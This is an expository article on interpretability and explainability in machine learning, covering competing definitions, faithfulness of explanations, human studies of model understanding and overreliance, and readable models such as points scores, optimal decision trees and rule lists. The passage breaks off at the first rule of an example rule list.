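# Interpretability and explainability as ways to reduce the work of understanding machine learning models

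## What it means to interpret a model and to explain one

People can understand a machine learning model by reading how it works, which is the concern of interpretability, or by getting a separate account of it, which is the concern of explainability. A machine learning model is a program that takes its behaviour from data. Engineers choose a general form, such as a list of if-then rules or a neural network, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until the outputs fit a collection of past cases. Given a new case, described by input variables such as income or age, the trained model returns an output. Practitioners call this output a prediction even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels a photograph. Programmers put each step of ordinary software there on purpose, so a colleague can ask them why. Nobody writes down reasons when a model is trained, and the result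 may consist of several million numbers that nobody chose.

Engineers need to know why a model produces its outputs, especially when something goes wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes medical researchers who noticed that their neural network for chest X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the images. The word identifies a type of X-ray machine and has no medical content, so the network's accuracy could drop sharply at a hospital with different equipment.

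Besides debugging models, people need to understand them to approve them or take them over from someone else. Before a bank or a hospital uses a model, somebody who did not build it has to approve it. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, notes that service providers may need explainability to show that they comply with the law. An engineer who inherits a model whose builder has moved on has to learn which parts she can safely change. The human burden in all these cases is the time people spend learning, reading and checking to answer a question about the model, plus the damage if they get the answer wrong.

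Black boxes, models whose workings a person cannot follow, take the most work to understand. Rudin says a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release, is a black box because it is secret. Rudin infers from its documentation that people could probably understand the model if the company published it. A large neural network would still be a black box if it were published, since even engineers who have every number in it cannot follow how it works.

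### One small model, read and explained

In Rudin's sense, interpreting a model means reading how the model itself turns inputs into outputs, and a model is interpretable to the degree that a person can do this. Explaining a model means giving a separate account of an output or behaviour, which may differ from how the model actually works. Rudin mainly has in mind a second, simpler model fitted to imitate the black box. A post-hoc explanation is an account that people produce after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be read.

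An invented example shows the difference. A lender has a model that estimates the risk that an applicant will default on a loan. Its two yes-or-no inputs are whether the applicant has recently made a late payment and whether they have high debt.

| | No high debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| **No recent late payment** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Recent late payment** | 0.30 | 0.60 |

This table is the whole model. A reader can look up the model's output for any applicant. She can also see that the two warning signs reinforce each other, because high debt adds 0.10 to the risk of an applicant with a clean payment record and 0.30 to the risk of one with a late payment. She can answer counterfactual questions, which ask what the model would output if a stated part of the input were different, by looking at a neighbouring cell.

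Now suppose the lender keeps the table to itself and tells an applicant with both warning signs, "The late payment mattered most." This is true in a reasonable sense, because her risk would fall from 0.60 to 0.20 without the late payment but only to 0.30 without the high debt. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.25, though, she probably wants to know whether paying down her debt would get her the loan. It would not, since 0.30 is still too high, but she would have to see the table or ask again to find that out.

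Even a table that a person can read in full shows only what the model outputs. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, lists facts that a readable model does not show, including how much any single training example influenced it. He illustrates this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but give almost the same fitted line. Similarly, the lender's table does not show whether the 0.60 is based on twelve past borrowers or twelve thousand. Reading a model also does not establish that it is fair, because an input variable that seems harmless can carry information about a protected one. Leblanc concludes that interpretability and explainability complement each other and that people should explain readable models too.

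Size also affects how easily people can understand a model. With twenty yes-or-no input variables instead of two, the same kind of table would have 1,048,576 cells. Each cell would be as easy to understand as before, but no one could take in the whole table.

### Other uses of the two words

*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) makes the same split as Rudin, treating interpretability as a passive property of a model and assigning post-hoc methods for opaque models to explainability. But the field has never agreed on its vocabulary, and papers, standards and contracts use at least four other conventions.

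Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and sorted the meanings into transparency and post-hoc interpretability. Transparency concerns how the model works, and it can exist at several levels. A person may be able to step through the entire calculation (simulatability), or may be able to make sense of each input variable, parameter and operation separately (decomposability). Experts may also understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it always arrives at a single solution. Post-hoc interpretability covers whatever else people can extract from a trained model, such as a verbal justification, a picture, or a list of similar past cases.

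Lipton's scheme is most useful for checking loose claims, such as the one engineers often make that linear models are interpretable by nature. These models multiply each input variable by a weight and add up the results. Lipton points out that a linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first test and one with heavily processed inputs fails the second. Even a weight that looks clear can mislead. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether old age is also an input.

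In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. He equates it with explainability and reserves the noun "explanation" for the post-hoc kind. Under this definition, people can reach the same understanding by reading a model or by being told about it. This suits Miller's aim of bringing in what psychologists and philosophers know about how people select and accept causes, but it works poorly for auditors, who have to know whether they are reading the model itself or being told about it.

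The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for the deeper kind of understanding. Its report *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) defines an explanation as a detailed description of the mechanism behind an output, of the sort an engineer needs for debugging, and an interpretation as what the output means to somebody who has to act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic. In the lender's case, an engineer would want to know that the two warning signs together put the applicant in the 0.60 cell, while a branch manager may need only "too risky for a standard loan".

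NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that the institute is now revising, uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why it did and what the decision means to the user. This distinction helps an organisation decide who should receive which information, but it can also cause misunderstanding. A buyer who follows NIST and a supplier who follows Rudin can both sign a contract that demands "explainability", even though the buyer expects an account of the mechanism and the supplier intends to deliver a separate summary.

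ISO/IEC avoid the dispute over terms by making explainability the umbrella term. Their specification, published in September 2025, notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" and defines explainability as the property of a system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. A note adds that this includes making interpretation possible. One broad term is convenient for a company that must satisfy several laws worded differently. ISO/IEC also keep the finer distinction, since their March 2025 draft defines "intrinsic interpretability" and "post-hoc explanation" separately.

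Rudin's usage is the most helpful for comparing how much work readers must do, because it shows where extra work comes in. Someone who reads the model itself has to understand it, while someone who reads an explanation has to understand the explanation and also check whether it is true of the model.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks call their work interpretability, which seems to conflict with reserving that word for models built to be read. The name makes more sense if we separate what researchers study from when they study it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) draws a distinction by subject: transparency addresses how a model functions internally, and post-hoc interpretation addresses how it behaves. Neural network researchers begin after training, but they study the model's internal workings. They record activations, the numbers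 that a network computes while it processes an input, and search them for features, which are patterns that stand for something a person can name. This is a way of reading the model, though it takes much effort, and Lipton had already allowed that people can interpret opaque models after the fact. The name still fits only partly, because a researcher who labels a pattern "late payment" has added her own description, which can be as wrong as any other explanation.

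### Local and global accounts, and faithfulness

An account of a model is local if it concerns one prediction and inputs close to it, and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. "The late payment mattered most" is local, because the lender said it about one applicant. "High debt always raises the risk" is global, and both rows of the table support it.

A local explanation can mislead people who apply it to other cases. A late payment adds 0.40 to the risk for an applicant with high debt but 0.20 for an applicant without, and each figure is correct only for that kind of applicant. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter make the same point about simple models that engineers fit to a small region of a complicated one, which are accurate only for a "slice" of it. That slice can be very small. In image recognition, a common explanation is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels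 whose change would most affect the output, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. People check it in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first compares the explanation's outputs with the model's. Suppose the lender summarises its table as a sum that starts at 0.10 and adds 0.20 for a late payment and 0.10 for high debt. The sum matches the model in three of the four cells, but for applicants with both warning signs it gives 0.40 where the model gives 0.60. If one applicant in twenty has both, the lender can truthfully report that its summary agrees with the model for 95 per cent of applicants. That overall rate does not show where the errors fall. Here they all fall on the applicants with the highest risk, and the summary understates that risk by a third.

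The second check is whether the explanation describes the calculation the model performs. An explanation can reproduce every output and still describe a calculation that never took place. Rudin's example is the dispute over COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among its input variables, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history. COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, and outsiders cannot inspect it because its owner keeps it secret. The draft from ISO/IEC has a separate term, "behavioural accuracy", for agreement with the system's decisions.

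Which check matters depends on how people plan to use the explanation. Matching outputs are enough for someone who only wants to forecast the model's scores, but not for an engineer who wants to repair the model. If the explanation includes a race variable that the model never had, trying to remove that variable will not change the model.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin makes a stronger claim, that explanations of black boxes cannot be completely right. She argues that if an explanation matched its model completely, it would equal the model. Nobody would then need the original, which would have been interpretable all along. An explanation of a real black box therefore has to differ from the model somewhere, and she adds that the reader cannot tell where. If an explanation is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a reader who does not know when it is wrong cannot trust the explanation or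 the model behind it.

Most of this argument holds for explanations that stand in for a whole model. An account of the lender's model gets all four cells right only if it contains all four numbers. But a perfect imitation need not *equal* the original, because two models can agree on every output and work differently, as the COMPAS dispute shows. The conclusion still holds, because a readable model that always gave the same outputs as a neural network could replace the network in use, however either one worked inside.

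An explanation can be true without being a substitute for the model. "Without the late payment, this applicant's risk would be 0.20" is exactly true, but it is incomplete because it leaves out all other applicants. Miller's survey of the social sciences suggests that people want incomplete explanations. They rarely expect the full cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened rather than some particular other thing, which is easier to answer. For example, to explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to mention the six legs, without describing the wings and eyes.

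Rudin finds statements such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have qualified" insufficient for serious decisions, partly because judges and loan officers often have to combine the model's score with information the model lacks, and one such statement doesn't show them how. Her worry about trust applies much less to these counterfactual statements, because anyone who can run the model can test one by changing the input and running it again. There is no check that simple for a statement about the model's inner workings, such as "the model relied on race".

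A true but partial explanation can also create a false belief. The applicant who hears that the late payment mattered most may conclude that her debt hardly counts, even though paying it off would halve her risk. Whoever gives the explanation chooses which true statements to include, and Leblanc quotes the observation that the two sides have opposing interests in most situations where people request explanations. A lender that doesn't want to discuss how it treats debt can mention only the late payment and still say nothing false.

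The reply to Rudin succeeds when the reader has one specific question, known in advance, and can check the answer. This is true of an applicant deciding whether to pay down her debt, but usually not of an engineer looking for a fault, because each question she asks depends on the previous answer.

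## Measuring the work a person needs to understand a model

People only have to learn a tool for understanding models once, but each question takes further work to use the tool, check its answers and correct the wrong ones. Whether the tool saves work therefore depends on how often they will use it.

Suppose an engineer needs 20 minutes to answer a question about a model unaided. A new tool takes her 240 minutes to learn and then 2 minutes per question, so it saves her 18 minutes each time. Dividing 240 by 18 gives a little over 13, so learning the tool saves her time overall only if she has at least 14 questions. For 14 questions, she would spend 268 minutes with the tool, including the time to learn it, and 280 without it.

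This assumes that the tool is as reliable as she is. Suppose instead that it gives her a wrong answer to one question in ten, and that each wrong answer leads to 120 minutes of pointless repairs. Errors then add an average of 12 minutes per question, and she saves time overall only from the 41st question. If she checks every answer, each check takes 6 minutes and catches any error, and she answers the failed questions herself, then each question takes her 10 minutes on average and she saves time overall from the 25th. But if a check takes 16 minutes, each question takes as long on average as working unaided, and she never recovers the time she spent learning.

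Most experiments measure only one or two of these quantities. A tool that helps people finish faster may also give them more to check, or lead to errors that nobody notices until later.

### Three ways to test whether people understand

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers were judging interpretability by the standard "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted tests into three levels. At the most demanding level, specialists use the model in their real work, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers measure whether the specialists catch more errors. The middle level uses ordinary people and a simplified task, which is cheaper and gives the researcher more control. The cheapest level uses no people. The researcher uses a property that a computer can measure, such as the depth of a decision tree (a flow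 chart of questions that ends in an output), as a stand-in for ease of reading.

Two simplified tasks are especially common. In a simulation task, people see an input and predict the model's output. In a counterfactual task, they answer counterfactual questions like those about the lender's table, or say what change would produce a different output. Researchers score the answers by whether they match the model's behavior, not by whether they match the truth. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), for example, participants predicted how a model would classify pictures of birds and scored a point for matching the model even when it misidentified the bird.

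Doshi-Velez and Kim accept tests without people once experiments have shown that the measured property makes models easier to use. Researchers often skip that step. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of supposedly readable models, relies on a depth limit to make its decision trees simulatable, which is only a reasonable guess about what people can follow.

### Working through small models by hand

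In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked each of 1,000 people recruited online to work out by hand what three small models would output. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with only three nodes in its hidden layer. The logistic regression turns a linear model's weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". Each hidden node in the neural network does its own multiplying and adding and passes the result on.

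The researchers laid out the arithmetic for the regression and the network as a worksheet with blanks, so participants didn't need to know what a neural network was. They used artificial data with input variables called a, b and so on, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about the subject. Then they changed one input and asked for the new output. For this "what if" question, participants working on the regression or the network could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them.

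Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried.

| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulating the model** | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| **"What if" question** | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| **Both** | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

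Half of the correct answers were "yes", so someone who guessed every time would get about half right. If everyone who could not work through a model guessed, only about 54 per cent of participants simulated the tree, 27 per cent the regression and 20 per cent the network. Guessing alone could explain the group's score on the network's "what if" question. The difference between the regression and the network on simulation could also be due to chance, perhaps because the two worksheets looked much alike.

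These results support the usual ranking of the three kinds of model. But fewer than half of the participants got both questions about logistic regression right, even though engineers commonly call it interpretable and the model had at most five input variables.

Slack and colleagues treat the tasks as a minimum requirement for interpretability. Nobody should call a model interpretable if people cannot do them, but someone who does them correctly may still not know what the model is for or where it goes wrong. The tasks also have practical uses. A defence lawyer might want to verify that a computer calculated her client's risk score correctly, and to argue about how much the score would change if one fact about the client were different.

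### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure that works for any kind of model. They chose the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input, as a rough substitute for the steps a person would have to take. To count these operations, they rewrote the models' prediction code in plain Python and recorded every arithmetic operation and true-or-false test as the program ran.

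At each branch of a decision tree, the program performs three operations: it looks up a value (counted as arithmetic), tests whether it has reached the end of the path, and tests which way to go next. At the end of the path it needs only the first two. An input that passes five branches therefore takes 17 operations, and one that passes ten branches of the same tree takes 32. For a logistic regression or a neural network, the count is the same for every input because the program uses all the weights every time.

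Participants took longer as the number of operations rose. Some spent more than 30 minutes simulating a very small neural network, and Slack and colleagues suspect that these participants kept going only because they feared losing their pay. Accuracy clearly fell as operations increased for the decision trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two kinds of model.

They offer two possible reasons. The regressions and networks covered a narrower range of operation counts, and some participants may never have understood those worksheets. People also consistently failed with the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. The researchers did not test a tree or a regression of that size, so the failures may be specific to networks rather than a sign that people cannot follow more than 100 operations.

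### What slows readers down

Counting operations treats every step as equally hard. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity slow readers down the most. They used short lists of if-then rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, which nobody knows about beforehand. They recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who did well enough on practice questions and did not take a long break partway through.

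Newly defined concepts slowed people down the most. A rule list might, for example, introduce a made-up word for "rainy and grumpy" and use it in later rules. Each additional concept like this added about 6 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, compared with about 2 seconds for an additional item in the rules' outputs and about 1 second for an additional rule. Mentioning the same condition in several rules had no reliable effect.

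Readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when Lage and colleagues spelled out a combined condition every time than when they gave it a name and defined it once, as programmers learn to do. The researchers suggest that the names may have made the rules harder to scan. But participants saw each definition only once before moving on to another alien. A doctor who uses the same rules every day would soon learn the names, which might then save her time.

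Counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions in five of the six experiments, and participants got more of them wrong.

Greater complexity did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy, but they took longer to answer. The accuracy result seems to conflict with what Slack and colleagues found for decision trees, but Lage and colleagues had removed the people who could not do the task and told the rest to put accuracy before speed. If the researchers had measured only accuracy, a list of ten rules would have looked as easy to use as a list of two.

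More recent experiments show that presentation can matter as much as the kind of model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares two kinds of additive model. Additive models sum separate contributions, which a reader can look up on plots. The older kind also includes contributions from pairs of input variables. The newer kind, which the researchers designed themselves, plots a variable's effect separately for different conditions. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert were 65.4 per cent accurate with the newer kind and 30.8 per cent accurate with the older. People with more expertise did no better than others on the older kind. The study had only 25 participants, so the exact figures could easily change, but it suggests that we shouldn't assume experts can read a model just because it belongs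 to a readable family.

The way people ask questions about a model also affects how much work they need to understand it. TalkToModel lets people ask about a model's predictions in ordinary language, for example what the model would predict if a patient's glucose were 50. *SimXAI* (2026) describes a replacement for the part of the program that handles the conversation. Over 30 sessions, participants gave 227 correct answers with the replacement and 138 with the original, and they spent less time chatting with the replacement.

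### Why size is a poor guide

A model's size is the most popular measure that doesn't require human participants, and it works tolerably well within one kind of model. Slack and colleagues' participants became slower and less accurate as paths through decision trees grew longer. Size is harder to use across different kinds of model, because there is no common unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few input variables with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases that the model compares with new ones). A single prototype may contain far more information than a single variable.

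Even two versions of the same model can take different amounts of work to understand. The lender's table from the previous section has four numbers. The lender could also write the model as a formula that starts at 0.10 and adds 0.10 for high debt, 0.20 for a recent late payment, and another 0.20 if the applicant has both. The formula also has four numbers and gives the same output for every applicant. But a reader of the table finds the risk by looking in one cell, while a reader of the formula may have to add up all four numbers. However, the formula shows directly how much the two warning signs reinforce each other, which a reader of the table has to calculate.

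How much of a model a person has to read also depends on her question. To find out what a decision tree does with one applicant, she follows only one path, so even a tree with hundreds of branches may be quick to use. To answer the same question with a logistic regression, she needs every weight. But to find out whether the tree ever approves an applicant with high debt, she may have to read most of it, whereas with the regression she can start from the weight on debt.

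Engineers who try to minimise a model's size can also move complexity into parts that the measure does not count. *Literati* (2026) presents decision trees whose branches use more complicated tests than the usual check of whether a value is above a threshold. On one dataset, such a tree matched an ordinary tree's training accuracy with 25 end points instead of 35. On another, it needed 20 instead of 40. Each branch takes more effort to read, however, so counting end points is not enough to tell whether the smaller tree is easier to understand.

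People do not consistently prefer short explanations. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people on how plausible they found various rules. They found no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas people tended to prefer longer ones. Plausibility differs from ease of use, though. Fürnkranz and colleagues count one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and people can find a rule plausible but still make mistakes when applying it.

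### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can simulate a model also notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw a version with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and half saw only the prediction. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

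People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at simulating it. Those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the worst of the four groups, worse even than people who saw no weights. But being able to simulate the model did not improve anyone's decisions. On typical apartments, people who could see the two-variable model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-variable black box, although they would have made better estimates by accepting them.

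The researchers then added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued the bathrooms alone at roughly a million dollars, so its price for the apartment was far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake *less* than participants who could not. A second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, had the same result.

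Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange apartment. Two further experiments fit this account. When participants had to estimate each price themselves before they saw the model, seeing the weights did no harm. In the last experiment, seeing the weights did harm only when participants were not warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms.

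Knowing how a model works can still help people. The weights distracted the participants, who were members of the public judging one apartment at a time, but they helped the researchers find the model's weak points. The researchers saw from the weights that the model put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and used this to design the apartment that the model would misprice. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box.

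### When people bother to check

People often accept a computer's wrong answer without checking it, which researchers call overreliance. Many experiments have found that explanations do not reduce overreliance and sometimes make it worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people are making a sensible choice, though overreliance is often blamed on laziness or too much trust. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain by being right, and they skip the explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task.

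The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it would discover the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no noticeable difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, with 50 squares along each side, the route reduced overreliance, as the researchers had predicted, because following a route takes much less work than solving such a maze alone. When they gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which takes effort to trace, people relied on wrong answers as often as they did with no explanation. When they coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed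 a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

Mazes are a favourable case because people can easily see when a route is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that ease of verification explains the confusing record of experiments on AI advice. In their view, an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept a recommendation only if it makes the recommendation easier to verify, and most explanations do not. They give the example of a program that highlights the words behind its answer. If the question is where Einstein was born and the program highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can see that the answer is right. If the program classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise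 for the special effects, the reader learns the reason for the classification but still has to read the review, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

To support this, Fok and Weld list 29 tests from earlier studies and ask whether people and AI together did better than either did alone. They did in all five tests where the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. They did in only three of the other 24, and in those three they did just as well when people saw the AI's answers and how confident it was, without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and knowing that an explanation had worked could have made them more likely to decide that it did.

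Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are a better test, and they mostly agree with Fok and Weld. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that only make it sound more authoritative. It reports that explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Inconsistencies in the explanations of wrong answers also made people more cautious.

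Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured time as well as errors. Participants checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. The researchers had deliberately made about 30 per cent of these facts wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation from a language model. The paragraphs and the explanations made people faster by about the same amount. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more of the errors. Measuring only speed would not have shown this difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers had told the language model to justify each answer, right or wrong.

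Fok and Weld argue that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If a highlighted route leads to the exit of a maze, the person in the maze does not care whether the AI found the exit that way. They limit this argument to people deciding whether to take an AI's advice, and set aside debugging and auditing. An engineer who asks why a network misreads X-rays wants a fact about the network, so she has to verify the explanation itself.

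## Models built so that a person can read them

An engineer who reads a model itself has no separate explanation to verify. This only helps if the model is small enough to read, so the programs that train readable models have to keep them small as well as accurate. They usually search for the model with the lowest total of two costs:

total cost = average error on past cases + C × number of parts

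*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats the training of most readable models as a version of this formula. The parts may be the input variables in a points score, the end points of a decision tree or the rules in a list. The engineer sets C, the penalty for each additional part. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) points out that if the error is the share of past cases the model gets wrong, a C of 0.01 makes one extra rule count as much as getting another 1 per cent of the cases wrong. A lender with 10,000 past borrowers would then add a rule only if it removed at least 100 mistakes. With a C of 0.001, removing ten would be enough, and the model would probably grow.

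The formula does not measure whether a particular reader can follow the resulting model. Rudin and colleagues recommend training several models that meet the same requirements and asking specialists to choose among them, because the specialists' reasons for their choice show the engineer what else to penalise or forbid.

### Points scores

A points score is a linear model with few input variables and small whole-number weights. Doctors use one called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. The doctor adds up the points and finds the matching risk in a table, from 1.9 per cent for no points to 18.2 per cent for six. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and an earlier stroke has four points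 and a risk of 8.5 per cent. Without the high blood pressure, the patient would have three points and a risk of 5.9 per cent.

A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂. Other developers train a logistic regression and round its weights, which can make the model much less accurate. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a regression whose largest weights are 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns them into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first three inputs count equally and the fourth no longer counts at all. Doubling the weights before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is much closer to the original proportions, but there are infinitely many multipliers to choose from.

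The program FasterRisk works in three steps. First, it builds a small set of inputs by adding one at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each size, and gives the inputs weights that need not be whole numbers. It then collects other small sets of inputs that predict almost as well. Finally, it tries a range of multipliers on each model and rounds the weights one by one, checking how each choice affects the error. The multiplier changes only the table that converts points into risk, so the reader still adds small whole numbers.

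The program produces many scores within minutes, and Liu and colleagues show two for judging whether a breast lesion is malignant. The two scores predict about equally well for patients who were not in the training data.

| Points for | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| **Oval shape** | −2 | none |
| **Irregular shape** | 4 | 4 |
| **Clearly bounded margin** | −5 | −5 |
| **Spiky margin** | 2 | 2 |
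| **Age 45 or over** | none | 1 |
| **Age 60 or over** | 3 | 3 |

A woman of 65 who has an irregular lesion with a clearly bounded margin gets 2 points on Score A and 3 on Score B, and each score's table converts her total into a risk of 50 per cent. A woman of 40 with the same kind of lesion gets −1 on both, but her risk is 28.6 per cent under Score A and 21.9 per cent under Score B. Both scores belong to a Rashomon set, which is the set of all models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. A doctor can choose between them by asking whether it makes medical sense to treat a woman of 40 differently from one of 50. A doctor who reads only one score may mistake its points for facts about breast cancer.

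RiskSLIM, an older program described in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016), searches for the best possible score and proves that it has found it. The true error is slow to compute, so the program uses a simpler estimate that is never too high. It splits the possible combinations of points into regions and discards a region if the lowest estimated error there is higher than the error of the best score so far. When it reaches a promising set of whole-number points, it computes the true error and uses the result to improve the estimate. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 inputs, it came within 10 per cent of the best possible objective value in 9 minutes and found the best score after almost four hours.

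The proof is useful when a score isn't accurate enough. A hospital might require that the score use at most five inputs, or that some input never lower the risk. If the best score that meets these requirements is still too inaccurate, the hospital knows that it has to relax one of them, because further searching won't find a better score. A developer who rounded weights by hand could not tell whether the requirements or the rounding had caused the inaccuracy.

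People can work with a points score as long as they can keep its items in mind. Rudin and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can handle about seven things at once. They also compare a score with points of 4, 4, 2, 2 and −6 with one that uses 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8. Both have five terms, but few people could work out what would offset a new diagnosis in the second without a calculator. More inputs also create more chances for typing errors. If a clerk mistypes one entry in a hundred, about 5 per cent of forms with five entries will contain a mistake, compared with 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries, roughly the number of variables COMPAS can require.

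### Decision trees

A points score adds points for each sign separately, so it cannot easily represent a rule such as "high debt matters only after a late payment". A decision tree can represent this rule by testing debt only on the branch for applicants with a late payment.

Since the 1980s most programs have grown trees greedily. CART, the best known, picks the question that best separates the past cases, does the same within each branch, and prunes the tree afterwards. It never revises an early question. Suppose borrowers default mainly when they earn in one currency and owe in another. Half of them earn euros and half earn francs, and in each group half owe euros and the other half owe francs. Asking only about the currency of their income, or only about the currency of their debt, does not help to separate good borrowers from bad ones. A greedy program may therefore begin with an irrelevant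 question, although these two together would separate the borrowers well.

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, a program that searches for the tree with the lowest total of error and a penalty for end points. For every unfinished tree, it calculates the lowest total that any completed version could have. If a finished tree already has a total that low, GOSDT drops the unfinished one and everything that could grow from it. It also solves each group of cases only once, even if several series of questions lead to the same group. Rudin and colleagues compare GOSDT with CART on Monk 2, a small benchmark dataset. CART grew a tree with 16 end points that classified 69.4 per cent of new cases correctly, and GOSDT found one with nine that classified 73.2 per cent correctly. Rudin and colleagues picked this dataset to show that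 the gap can be large, so the result is not a measure of the usual gap.

Finding an optimal tree takes a lot of computing, especially when the inputs are numerical. If past borrowers had 5,000 different incomes, the tree could divide them at 4,999 places. Some programs save time by ignoring many of these places, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut reduced the best possible accuracy from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent. In 2021 Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit for a search of about ten minutes at thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no inputs. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a way to speed up GOSDT using guesses from a larger model trained beforehand. On two datasets, about rearrest and credit, the faster version generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial program for optimal trees.

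Each extra level of a decision tree adds at most one question for a loan officer who follows a single path, but it can double the number of paths that an auditor of the whole tree has to check. A tree with ten levels can have 1,024 paths.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a tree with only one long branch. The reader tries the rules in order and stops at the first that applies. Angelino and colleagues trained one to predict whether a person will be arrested again within two years, using the data that ProPublica had collected for its investigation of COMPAS:

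1. A man aged 18 to 20: yes.
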